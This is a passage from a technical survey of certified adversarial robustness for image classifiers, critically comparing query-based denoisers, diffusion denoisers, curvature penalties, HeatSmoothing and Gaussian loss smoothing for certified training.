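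Lower variance explains only part of the improvement from 5.1% to 35.5%. The autoencoder adds 8 points even with exact gradients, partly because the encoder adds trainable weights. A cleaner measure is the drop from using estimated instead of exact gradients, which is 25 points without the autoencoder and 3 with it.

In the table, query-based training also beats backpropagation through the classifier without an autoencoder, 35.5% to 30.2%, but this result depends on a weak baseline. Salman and colleagues reported 41% for backpropagation at this radius, although they chose the best σ for each radius. At radius 0.25, they reported 56%, compared with 52% in Zhang and colleagues' run.

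Pre-training the denoiser on mean squared error lowered the result from 35.5% to 26.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a poor local optimum. But the pre-trained version also had fewer epochs of query-based training and a much lower learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Larger images and the number of queries

Compression discards detail, which matters more for larger images. Zhang and colleagues tested a ten-class subset of ImageNet, compressing about 150,000 pixel values to 1,152 numbers. At radius 0.5, denoised smoothing with backpropagation certified 69% of images. Adding the autoencoder reduced this to 54%, and estimating the gradient coordinate by coordinate reduced it to 43%. Random directions with the same 1,152 queries gave only 12%. The linear calculation predicts a relative error of about 1, as on CIFAR-10, so variance in a locally linear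 loss does not explain why random directions did so much worse here.

The method also works outside classification. Zhang and colleagues defended a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from incomplete measurements, and attacked it with perturbations of length 2. The root-mean-square error was 0.493 without a defence, 0.262 with direct query-based training and 0.217 with the autoencoder. Backpropagation with the autoencoder gave 0.215. These errors were measured under a single attack and are not certified bounds.

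Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 5.8 billion queries, because it makes 600 passes through 50,000 images, with one noise draw per image and 193 queries per draw. The same number of queries would certify 58,000 images with 100,000 noisy copies each. At a dollar per thousand queries, training would cost almost six million dollars. Each pass took 29 minutes, compared with one minute for backpropagation without the autoencoder, so the full schedule takes about 12 days on one GPU. Halving the length of the compressed vector would halve the number of queries, and with exact gradients it lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only 1.4 points.

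### A denoiser with skip connections

*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) keeps the query-based gradients but changes the denoiser and its loss. The new denoiser, RDUNet, shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, bypassing the narrowest layer.

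The loss has three terms. One is the stability loss, and another compares the classifier's outputs for each clean image and its denoised copy. The third, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distributions of these outputs over many images. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, all from Verma and colleagues' own runs, with 192 queries for the query-based methods:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
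|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, pixels, random | 42% | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| RDUNet, pixels, random | 78% | 59% | 38% | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues, autoencoder, by coordinate | 71% | 53% | 33% | 12% |
| RDUNet, autoencoder, by coordinate | 80% | 61% | 43% | 23% |
| Denoised smoothing, backpropagation | 71% | 53% | 41% | 26% |
| Noise training of the classifier | 76% | 61% | 43% | 26% |

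With the autoencoder, RDUNet matches noise training at radius 0.5 without changing the classifier. On STL-10, a dataset of 96 × 96 images, it raised certified accuracy at the same radius from 26% to 47%. In the table, denoised smoothing with backpropagation reaches 41%, and Zhang and colleagues' query-based method does not beat it, which supports the doubt about their baseline.

Verma and colleagues attribute their gains to lower variance, having measured a variance of 0.0001 for gradient estimates with RDUNet and 0.00032 with the denoiser that Zhang and colleagues used. This is weak evidence, because the variance of a random-direction estimate is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. A network with a smaller gradient therefore gives estimates with lower variance, even if they point no closer to the direction of the true gradient. For a locally linear loss, the relative error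 with 192 directions in 3,072 dimensions is 4 with either denoiser.

The new loss seems to account for much of the gain, at least with the autoencoder. Trained on the stability loss alone, RDUNet certified 36% at radius 0.5, about what Zhang and colleagues reported for their denoiser. Adding the other two terms raised this to 43%.

At radius 0.75, RDUNet with the autoencoder certified 30% of images when training used 20 queries per image, but only 23% with 192. This is hard to explain, because more queries should give a better gradient estimate, and Verma and colleagues do not discuss it. Differences of a few points in their tables may therefore mean little.

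### Diffusion models as denoisers

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made one as the denoiser in denoised smoothing. Their method needs no gradient from the classifier and doesn't query it until certification.

Hedayatnia and colleagues set out how it works. During its training, the diffusion model sees images of the form √ᾱ x + √(1 − ᾱ) ε, where ε is standard normal noise and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. Dividing by √ᾱ gives x plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ). The defender picks the level at which this equals σ, which is ᾱ = 0.8 for σ = 0.5, and multiplies the noisy image x + δ by √ᾱ. The model returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and the denoised image is

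x̂ = x + δ − σε̂.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over many small steps. Carlini and colleagues used this single step because it is faster and because errors accumulate over repeated steps.

The single-step formula is closely related to the value form. Let p_σ(t) be the density of noisy images, which is the average of q_σ(t − x) over clean images x. Taking the gradient of q_σ and dividing by p_σ(t) gives

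E[x | t] = t + σ² ∇log p_σ(t),

a result called Tweedie's formula. The denoised image with the smallest expected squared error is thus the noisy image plus a step along the gradient of a log density. A diffusion model learns this gradient from images alone.

Using an existing diffusion model as the denoiser has largely overtaken query-based training for ordinary photographs. The diffusion denoiser in the previous section certified 64% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 31% for Salman and colleagues' surrogate method, but it was also paired with a much stronger classifier. Query-based training may still be useful for specialised images, such as medical scans, if no good diffusion model exists for them. Verma and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a diffusion model with query-based gradients. Their model did better than the older denoisers but worse than RDUNet.

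A diffusion denoiser makes errors, so the classifier receives images unlike its training data (the covariate shift from the first section). Substituting δ = σε into the single-step formula gives x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂), so any error in the predicted noise stays in the image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoised images differed more from the clean ones as σ grew, in both Euclidean distance and a measure of perceived similarity.

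Their September 2025 repair searches for noise vectors ε that make the classifier fail on the denoised image, then trains the classifier on the results. They report higher certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But both steps need the classifier's gradients, and the second changes its weights, so a defender who can only send queries cannot use this repair. Such a defender could instead retrain the denoiser on the stability loss, which again requires surrogates or query-based gradients.

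### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues claim that their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (April 2026), needs neither noise training nor a denoiser. It evaluates the network once, at the clean image, and approximates the layers before the last by a linear function of the noise. Gaussian noise on the input then gives approximately Gaussian logits, whose mean and covariance follow from the network's derivatives and last-layer weights. The method approximates the distribution of the resulting class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Instead of running the network on 100,000 noisy images, it draws 100,000 samples from this Dirichlet distribution and counts how often each class ranks first. It then puts the resulting lower bound into Cohen and colleagues' radius formula.

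On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the method reportedly reached 81% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 41% for noise training, and took 0.7 seconds to certify each image instead of 9.8. On ImageNet, it reportedly reached 58% at the same radius, compared with 45%.

These figures are not certified accuracies in Cohen and colleagues' sense. Lin and colleagues also ran ordinary randomized smoothing on a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier was correct on 8% of images, which is worse than guessing, so no valid method could certify it as correct on 81% of them. The confidence bound accounts for error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution but not for error in the linear approximation, which assumes small noise, and the noise here has a typical length of 28. Lin and colleagues prove a separate bound on the error of the Dirichlet step, but it assumes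 the logits are already Gaussian.

Even an exact calculation for the linear approximation would not certify robustness under Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which requires the same base classifier at every input. This method builds a new approximation around each image, so an attacker who perturbs the image also changes the approximation. The method also needs the network's derivatives and last-layer weights, so a defender with only query access cannot use it.

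### Attackers with query access

Attackers who can only query a classifier estimate its gradients in the same way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) proposes that the classifier's owner alter the returned probabilities so that the estimated gradient points in a misleading direction while the top class stays the same. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of one standard attack from 88% to 4% within a limit of 1,000 queries. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded on up to 30% of images in a test on ImageNet, and the defence does not certify a radius. It would probably also mislead a customer who was trying to train a denoiser by queries, because the customer also estimates gradients from the returned probabilities.

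## Penalties on slope and curvature derived from input noise

When the noise is small, its average effect on a loss depends only on the derivatives of the loss at the clean image. A defender could replace sampling with a penalty on those derivatives. Most work of this kind starts from a Taylor expansion or the heat equation and does not sample Stein's identities.

### The curvature term in the noisy loss

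For small noise, a second-order expansion of the loss ℓ(x) at an image x gives the same approximation as the heat equation:

E[ℓ(x + δ)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) trace(∇²ℓ(x)).

*Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) uses this expansion to explain why noise reduces overfitting in networks that estimate probability densities. An overfitted density has a sharp peak at each training point, so the loss (the negative log density) curves steeply upwards there, and the trace term penalizes that curvature.

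The expansion fails if the trace changes within the reach of the noise. Kinks can cause this, as the ReLU example showed, but so can a smooth loss on a confidently classified image. Take the two-class loss log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the margin of the true class, and suppose the noise changes the margin by a normal amount with standard deviation s. At z = 10, the loss rises as follows:

| s | Actual increase | Predicted increase |
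|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000029 | 0.000023 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.00057 |

The loss is almost flat at the clean image, so the expansion predicts almost no increase. But with s = 5, one noisy copy in 44 crosses the decision boundary, where the loss is large. Grandvalet (1997), in *Noise Injection*, used the heat equation to reach a similar conclusion, that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally.

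### Bishop's slope penalty

The trace can also be negative, so a training method that minimized the expansion directly could lower its loss without limit by curving the network to make the trace ever more negative. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that, for squared error, a penalty on slopes alone has the same minimum.

Let y(x) be the network's output, t the target and ½(y − t)² the error. The noise then adds

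(σ²/2) (‖∇y‖² + (y − t) trace(∇²y)).

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the second term, which does not affect the result.) The first term is never negative, but the second can have either sign. Averaging over all targets that occur with the same input turns y − t into y(x) − E[t | x]. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best output without noise is exactly E[t | x], and small noise shifts it only by an amount of order σ². The second term therefore contributes only at order σ⁴ near the minimum, and dropping it leaves

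E[½(y − t)²] + (σ²/2) E‖∇y‖².

For a linear network y = w·x, this is exact at any noise level because the second derivative of y is zero. The noise adds (σ²/2)‖w‖², which is the weight-decay penalty.

The two losses share a minimum but differ elsewhere, so stopping training early may produce different weights under each. The slope penalty is also easier to compute, because its gradient with respect to the weights needs second derivatives of the network, while that of the trace needs third derivatives. Bishop also describes training without noise or a penalty, then correcting the weights in one step using the Hessian of the error with respect to the weights.

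For cross-entropy with an output y between 0 and 1, the penalty becomes ‖∇y‖²/(y(1 − y)). If a is the logit, then ∇y = y(1 − y)∇a, so the penalty equals y(1 − y)‖∇a‖². The weight on ‖∇a‖² is 0.25 at y = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at y = 0.99. The penalty therefore has little effect on confident predictions, where the expansion also failed to capture the danger.

Bishop's theorem requires small noise, so it does not describe the noise training that Cohen and colleagues used, where the noise often moves an image across a decision boundary.

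### Model gradients and data gradients

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, express the effect of noise through the distribution of the images instead of the curvature of the loss. By the heat equation, the average noisy loss changes with σ² at half the average trace of its Hessian. Integrating by parts over the images moves one derivative from the loss to the density of the data:

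d/d(σ²) E[−log F_y(x)] = ½ E[∇log F_y(x) · ∇log p_σ(x | y)].

Here p_σ(x | y) is the density of noisy images of class y, and both expectations are over noisy images. This is the same step used to prove Stein's lemma, but with the data density in place of the Gaussian.

Pang and colleagues call this result gradient alignment, but training favours a negative product because that lowers the loss. They accordingly write that noise pushes the model's gradient towards the opposite of the data gradient. If the images of a class have a bell-shaped density and the classifier's confidence also peaks at the centre of the class, the two gradients point the same way, so the product is positive and noise raises the loss. A flatter confidence curve would make this increase smaller.

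The formula also agrees with Bishop's. If the classifier returns the true class probabilities, Bayes' rule reduces the average product to E‖∇log F_y‖², which is Bishop's cross-entropy penalty. An accurate classifier's gradients therefore agree with the data gradients on average, and noise penalizes this agreement.

Pang and colleagues connect their formula with an earlier report that the input gradients of smoothed classifiers resemble recognizable image features. They take both as evidence that robust training has something in common with learning to generate images. The formula alone is weak support for this, because the noise term opposes the data gradient.

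### Retraining a network to match its noisy average

Bishop derived a penalty from input noise, while *Adversarial Boot Camp* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) uses a penalty to imitate the effect of noise. Its method, HeatSmoothing, starts from a trained network f and retrains it so that a single evaluation approximates f_σ(x), the average of f under noise.

The smoothed function f_σ is the solution at time 1 of the heat equation ∂f/∂t = (σ²/2) trace(∇²f), starting from f. The method divides this time into n steps of length h = 1/n. Each step looks for a new function v that satisfies

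v − f_k = (hσ²/2) trace(∇²v),

where f_k is the result of the previous step. If the data are spread uniformly, this v minimizes

E[½(v(x) − f_k(x))² + (hσ²/4)‖∇v(x)‖²].

The first term keeps v close to the previous network, and the second flattens v. The method therefore needs no labels and never computes a second derivative.

Several steps of the method approximate Gaussian smoothing better than one. For f(x) = sin(kx) with σk = 2, Gaussian smoothing multiplies the amplitude by exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, while one step multiplies it by 0.33 and five steps by 0.19.

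Three features of the method weaken its link to Gaussian smoothing:

- For a network with several classes, Campbell and colleagues use a penalty of (hσ²/2)‖∇v‖², twice the weight that the derivation gives. This doubles the variance of the noise that the method imitates. An earlier version, *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020), also multiplies the penalty by 5 on CIFAR-10 and reports the same results. Taken literally, the two factors raise a nominal σ of 0.1 to 0.32.
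- The data are not uniform. With a density ρ, each step solves v − f_k = (hσ²/2)(trace(∇²v) + ∇log ρ · ∇v) instead. The extra term corresponds to noise that drifts towards regions with more data. Real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, so this drift can be strong.
- The main version of the loss compares the class probabilities of the old and new networks but penalizes the slope of the new network's logits. The heat equation requires the same function in both terms.

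### Estimating the slope penalty

For a network with K outputs, ‖∇v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a K × d matrix. Campbell and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. They draw a random vector w with K independent normal entries of variance 1/K.
2. They backpropagate the single number w·v(x) to the image and scale the resulting gradient to length 1, which gives a direction g.
3. They evaluate the network at x + 0.1g and compute the squared slope ((w·v(x + 0.1g) − w·v(x))/0.1)².
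4. They repeat this for ten vectors w and add up the results.

The weight update treats g as a constant, so training never backpropagates through a gradient. The random vectors have only K entries, so the variance of the estimate does not grow with the number of pixels.

Each squared slope averages about ‖∇v‖²/K, so ten of them add up to the full penalty on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only 1% of it on ImageNet, which has a thousand. The earlier version multiplied the ImageNet penalty by 100, which happens to cancel this reduction, but *Adversarial Boot Camp* has no multiplier.

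### Results of HeatSmoothing

On CIFAR-10, the method took five steps of 200 epochs each at σ = 0.1. Campbell and colleagues' curves show higher certified accuracy for it than for noise training or SmoothAdv at the same σ. With the 10,000 noisy copies they used, the largest certifiable radius at Cohen and colleagues' confidence level is about 0.32, so the comparison covers only small perturbations.

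On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the earlier version trained for several steps of about two days each, but training ended early and certified accuracy was lower than with noise training or SmoothAdv. *Adversarial Boot Camp* instead trained for one epoch, added Gaussian noise to half the training images, and obtained certificates comparable to those of the other two methods. Its top-five accuracy on clean images was 86.1%, compared with 85.3% for noise training and 78.8% for SmoothAdv.

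Campbell and colleagues also attacked the networks. The table gives the median length of the perturbation that each attack needed. On ImageNet, an attack had to push the true class out of the top five:

| | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DDN | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeatSmoothing | 0.77 | 0.54 | 2.76 | 1.07 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.77 | 0.48 | 3.56 | 1.15 |
| Noise training | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.68 | 1.21 |
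| Undefended | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-10, HeatSmoothing is only slightly more robust than the undefended network. On ImageNet the gain is clear, but the other two defences do about as well or better. The table may overstate the robustness of those two defences, because the attacks on them maximized the average loss under noise, an objective that Salman and colleagues had found weak.

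It is also unclear how much of the ImageNet result comes from the penalty. Only the version that added noise to the training images succeeded, and networks trained without noise are hard to certify anyway. The same doubt applies to a second experiment, in which one epoch of HeatSmoothing raised the median certified radius of an adversarially trained network from 0.08 to 0.42. Training with the same noise but without the penalty would separate the two effects.

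### What a single evaluation can guarantee

*Adversarial Boot Camp* describes its network as certified with a single evaluation, but the certified radii in its experiments come from Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure. HeatSmoothing skips only the first stage of that procedure, which guesses the top class from a few noisy copies. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image on a CPU took 13.60 seconds with HeatSmoothing and 13.74 with ordinary randomized smoothing. Classifying an image without a certificate took 0.005 seconds with HeatSmoothing, about ten times faster than the 0.048 seconds with ordinary smoothing.

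The sampled certificate also covers only the majority vote of the new network under noise, not its fast prediction on the clean image.

Campbell and colleagues also give a bound that needs no sampling, R = 1.25σ(v_A − v_B), where v_A and v_B are the network's two highest class probabilities. This is the constant slope bound from the section on certificates, and it holds if v is exactly a Gaussian average. A trained network only approximates one. If each of its probabilities is within e of the true Gaussian average at every point the attacker can reach, the same argument gives

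R = 1.25σ(v_A − v_B − 4e).

With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.75, the radius is 0.094 for e = 0, 0.044 for e = 0.1 and zero for e = 0.19. Campbell and colleagues do not bound e, and measuring it on test images would not be enough, because the bound must also hold at perturbed images. A network without sampling can therefore predict faster and show some measured robustness, but its certificate depends on an approximation that nobody has verified.

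### The smoothed Hessian of a ReLU network

HeatSmoothing avoids second derivatives, whereas SmoothHess, the method of Torop and colleagues, estimates them directly. SmoothHess is the clearest test of the gradient form on real networks. It is used to explain a trained network's predictions by finding pairs of pixels that act together. It does not change the network or certify a radius, so it is not a defence.

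The method samples the gradient form, which takes one backpropagation per noise draw. Averaging the same gradients also estimates the smoothed gradient with almost no extra computation. The curvature estimate includes the kinks that the ordinary Hessian misses, because noisy inputs on different sides of a kink have different gradients, and weighting those gradients by the noise captures the difference.

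Torop and colleagues showed this by training a ReLU network on an artificial function, cx₁x₂, where c is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, each quadrant is equally likely under the noise, so the value form gives a smoothed cross-derivative of (5 + 3 + 12 − 10)/4 = 2.5 for every σ. The estimates for the trained network were close to 2.5 whenever σ² was above about 0.003. At smaller σ, they reflected local irregularities in the network. The usual alternative replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, and differentiates twice. It matched 2.5 only for a narrow range of SoftPlus's smoothing parameter.

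Torop and colleagues also prove that a number of draws proportional to d/ε² is enough, with high probability, to bring the error of the Hessian below ε, where the error is measured by its largest effect on a vector of length 1. The constants depend on the network and on σ, so the bound gives no usable sample size. They can also add a further dependence on d. To study a ball of radius r, Torop and colleagues set σ to about r/√d, so the noise typically has length r. For a linear function with gradient a, the second moment of one draw is then d²‖a‖²/r², which grows like d² instead of d.

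Their main experiments used the estimated gradient and Hessian to build a quadratic model of the network around each image. One test measured the model's mean squared error within a ball. Another looked for the perturbation that lowers the predicted class's probability most according to the model, and counted how many of the network's predictions survived it. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| | Error, radius 0.25 | Error, radius 1.0 | Survived, length 0.1 | Survived, length 0.3 | Survived, length 1.0 |
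|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 0.00098 | 0.12 | 62.5% | 26.5% | 4.5% |
| Smoothed gradient only | 0.013 | 0.49 | 65.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.25 | 64.5% | 31.0% | 7.5% |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.30 | 5.0 | 69.0% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

The smoothed Hessian cuts the local model's error by a factor of 13 at the smaller radius. Across three image datasets, two kinds of network output and three radii, SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 cases, even though Torop and colleagues tried only three values of σ for it and more than a hundred settings for SoftPlus.

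The Hessian adds much less to the attack. Most of the improvement over the ordinary gradient comes from averaging gradients, and at length 1.0 the attack works better without the Hessian. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network is too complex for a quadratic model to describe over such a large region. The attacks target the ordinary network, so they give no direct evidence about smoothed classifiers.

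The full matrix is large, with 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for an ImageNet image. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only its leading eigenvectors in future work.

### Penalizing the Hessian during training

A defence may need only one number from the Hessian. Taking the trace of the gradient form gives

trace(∇²f_σ(x)) = E[δ · ∇f(x + δ)] / σ².

This estimator needs one inner product per draw and no matrix. For a linear function with gradient a, its variance per draw is ‖a‖²/σ² in any dimension.

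However, a trace penalty would add little to noise training. By the heat equation, adding c · trace(∇²ℓ_σ) to the noisy loss is approximately the same as raising the noise variance from σ² to σ² + 2c, so the defender could train with more noise instead. The trace also misses curvature that cancels across directions. For example, curvatures of 10 in one direction and −10 in another contribute zero to the trace.

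Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, therefore penalize the size of the Hessian instead. Let f now be the margin between the predicted class and another class, and K_R the largest norm of its Hessian within distance R of x. For Euclidean perturbations, they prove that changing the answer to that class takes a perturbation at least as long as the largest R for which

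R ≤ f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + R K_R/2).

With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 1, the safe distance is 2 if the margin is linear and 1.24 if K_R = 1. The theorem requires a network with continuous second derivatives. For a ReLU network, the ordinary Hessian is zero between the kinks, so the formula would wrongly treat the network as linear.

Computing K_R would require a search over the whole ball, so Mustafa and colleagues penalize the gradient and the Hessian norm at the training image only. This makes training feasible but gives up the guarantee. They find the direction of greatest curvature in ten steps of gradient ascent. Each step needs only a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much computation as backpropagation. They then hold this direction fixed while updating the weights. The method uses exact derivatives and no noise.

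Mustafa and colleagues ran what they call preliminary experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They attacked each network with two versions of PGD, each with 50 steps and 10 random starts, and counted the worse result. On MNIST, the Hessian penalty did better than a penalty on the gradient alone only for perturbations larger than 4.0. On Fashion-MNIST, it also beat the gradient penalty, but adversarial training did better than the Hessian penalty for perturbations up to 4.0. The experiments measured accuracy under attack and provided no certificates, and both datasets are much easier than CIFAR-10.

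Stein's lemma could extend such a penalty to ReLU networks by replacing the ordinary Hessian with the smoothed one. But backpropagating through the sampled gradient form would miss how a unit's bias moves its kink. For example, the smoothed second derivative of a single unit max(x + b, 0) with a trainable bias b is φ((x + b)/σ)/σ, which depends on b. Each sampled term is δ/σ² if the unit is active at x + δ and zero otherwise, so its derivative with respect to b is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagating through vote counts similarly misses how the weights move the decision boundary. The value form avoids this problem because the unit's output changes continuously with b, but its variance is much higher.

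No published work since 2025 appears to have tested a curvature penalty estimated with Stein's lemma in training for randomized smoothing. Recent papers use other methods. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues use Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty to train the classifier that chooses the noise level. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a certified radius from the local Lipschitz constant, which limits slope, not curvature. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) penalizes an eigenvalue, but it does so to protect the class with the weakest certificates, and it analyzes perturbations of the network's weights.

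## Smoothing over weights in certified training

When the Gaussian noise is added to the weights instead of the pixels, Stein's lemma gives the gradient of the smoothed loss with respect to the weights, so the value-based estimator can train the network. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller et al., 2024) uses this estimator for certified training with a discontinuous loss. The method adds noise only during training, and the finished network has fixed weights.

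### Training on a bound

Deterministic certified training produces certificates without sampling. The attacker considered here may change each pixel value by up to a fixed limit. Finding the highest loss over all permitted images is generally intractable, so the defender computes an upper bound on it and trains the weights to lower that bound. To get the bound, the defender works out the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, then computes the cross-entropy loss from the lowest possible logit of the true class and the highest possible logits of the other classes.

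The methods for computing these ranges are called convex relaxations, and some give tighter ranges than others. Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. If two units both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP can only establish that it lies between −2 and 2. DeepPoly bounds each unit by linear functions of the units before it and traces these back to the pixels, so the two units cancel and the difference comes out as 0.

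A ReLU whose input v can be negative or positive is not linear, so DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines. If v ranges from l to u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is y = 0 or y = v, whichever leaves less area between the lines.

Two other methods lie between these. HBox treats the linear layers exactly but uses intervals for ReLUs whose sign is uncertain. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the ranges inside the network and DeepPoly for the final bound.

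### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained the same small network on MNIST with each method, for perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. It certified 86.8% of test images with IBP (the loosest method), 83.7% with HBox, 75.4% with CROWN-IBP and 70.2% with DeepPoly.

The HBox result is the most puzzling, because HBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. At the weights that are best for IBP, HBox would certify every image that IBP does, so a perfect optimizer would do at least as well with HBox. Jovanović and colleagues therefore attribute the result to optimization, and identify two properties of the loss that make it hard to optimize.

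One problem is that the bound can be discontinuous in the weights. For example, suppose a unit outputs max(x + w, 0) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For w ≤ 0, DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower line for the max, so the lower bound on the output is 1. For w > 0, it uses x + w instead, and the bound becomes w. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. If training tries to lower this bound from w = 0.5, gradient descent reduces w until it steps past 0. There the bound jumps back up to 1 and its slope is zero, so training stops at a bad point.

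The other property is sensitivity to small changes in the weights. If the first-layer weights shift by an amount t along the gradient, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in t. DeepPoly's bounds are ratios of polynomials in t, because the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), depends on the weights. For two hidden layers of 100 units, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case polynomial degree of 60,000. Ratios of such high-degree polynomials can have many local minima.

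A controlled test by Jovanović and colleagues supports the view that jumps harm training. They loosened IBP by widening the interval before each ReLU. Widening it by 1.5 on both sides gave a certified accuracy of 77.3%. They then widened it by a varying amount of at most 1.5, which makes the bound tighter but adds jumps. Certified accuracy rose to 79.6% when there were few jumps, but fell to 11.3%, about the same as guessing, when there were many.

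### The smoothed loss surface

Let J(θ) be the bound on the loss, and let ε ~ N(0, s²I) be noise on the weights. As with noise on the pixels, the smoothed loss E[J(θ + ε)] has derivatives of every order. Balauca and colleagues prove this for any J that grows more slowly than exp(‖θ‖²) by a fixed margin in the exponent, and show that the slope of the smoothed loss is bounded if the weights are bounded.

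For the single unit, the smoothed bound has slope

Φ(w/s) − φ(w/s)/s.

The first term is the average of the ordinary slopes, and the second is the jump's contribution. With s = 0.5, the slope is negative below w ≈ 0.26 and positive above it. Gradient descent on the smoothed bound therefore settles near 0.26 from either side, and the original bound is also low there.

Balauca and colleagues also prove that smoothing makes local minima shallower. In the simplest case, a flat-bottomed well of width 2 keeps 68% of its depth at the centre when s = 1, while a well of width 0.2 keeps only 8%, so smoothing removes narrow wells first. The proof covers one weight and assumes the noise rarely reaches beyond the well, so it does not guarantee that training finds a better minimum.

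Too much noise flattens the useful minima as well. When Balauca and colleagues plotted the DeepPoly loss of a small network along one direction, a poor local minimum disappeared at a noise level of s = 0.00005, and the surface was almost flat at s = 0.0005. But training worked best with s between 0.001 and 0.01, so such a plot is not a reliable way to choose the noise level.

### PGPE and its paired samples

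Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), a method from reinforcement learning, estimates the smoothed gradient from antithetic pairs. For each pair, it computes the bound with weights θ + ε and θ − ε on the same batch of images, without backpropagating through it. PGPE also adjusts s during training, using the derivative with respect to the noise level, with the average loss as a baseline.

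The main comparison used MNIST, a limit of 0.1 per pixel and a convolutional network called CNN3 with 5,200 weights. PGPE evaluated 256 perturbed networks per update, or 128 pairs. Balauca and colleagues certified all the trained networks with the same verifier, which is much more precise than any of the training bounds. The last column of the table below shows a cheaper method, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), which averages backpropagated gradients at two noisy copies of the weights. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the pixel limit, on a fixed network:

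| Training bound | Tightness | Ordinary gradients | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.55 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.68 | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 2.93 | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

PGPE hurts IBP because IBP's loss is already continuous and insensitive, so smoothing helps little, and PGPE replaces an exact gradient with a noisy one. If the loss is locally linear, 128 pairs in 5,200 dimensions give an estimate whose error is about 6.4 times the length of the gradient. Each update is also confined to the 128 sampled directions. For CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly, the exact gradient poorly predicts how the loss behaves away from the current point, so a noisy gradient of a smoother surface can be more useful. The RGS column fits this explanation, since RGS smooths with much less estimation noise and IBP loses only 0.8 points with it, compared with 4.2 with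 PGPE.

Some of the 1.5-point gains from PGPE over ordinary gradients may come from a better start, because the PGPE runs started from an adversarially trained network, while the ordinary runs started from random weights drawn by a scheme designed for IBP. Two other comparisons avoid this problem. DeepPoly did best among the PGPE runs, which all had the same kind of start. RGS also improved both tighter methods, using the same initialization and schedule as ordinary training.

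DeepPoly with PGPE beats IBP with ordinary gradients by only 0.3 points in certified accuracy, about one standard error for 10,000 test images. The gain in standard accuracy is clearer, from 96.0% to 97.4%.

The certified accuracies in the other settings, again with CNN3, were:

| Dataset and pixel limit | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, ordinary | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
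| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

At the larger limit on each dataset, IBP with ordinary gradients is still the best choice. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large limits require strong regularization. IBP regularizes strongly because its bound is so loose that a network can lower it only by becoming very easy to certify.

### Averaging gradients across jumps

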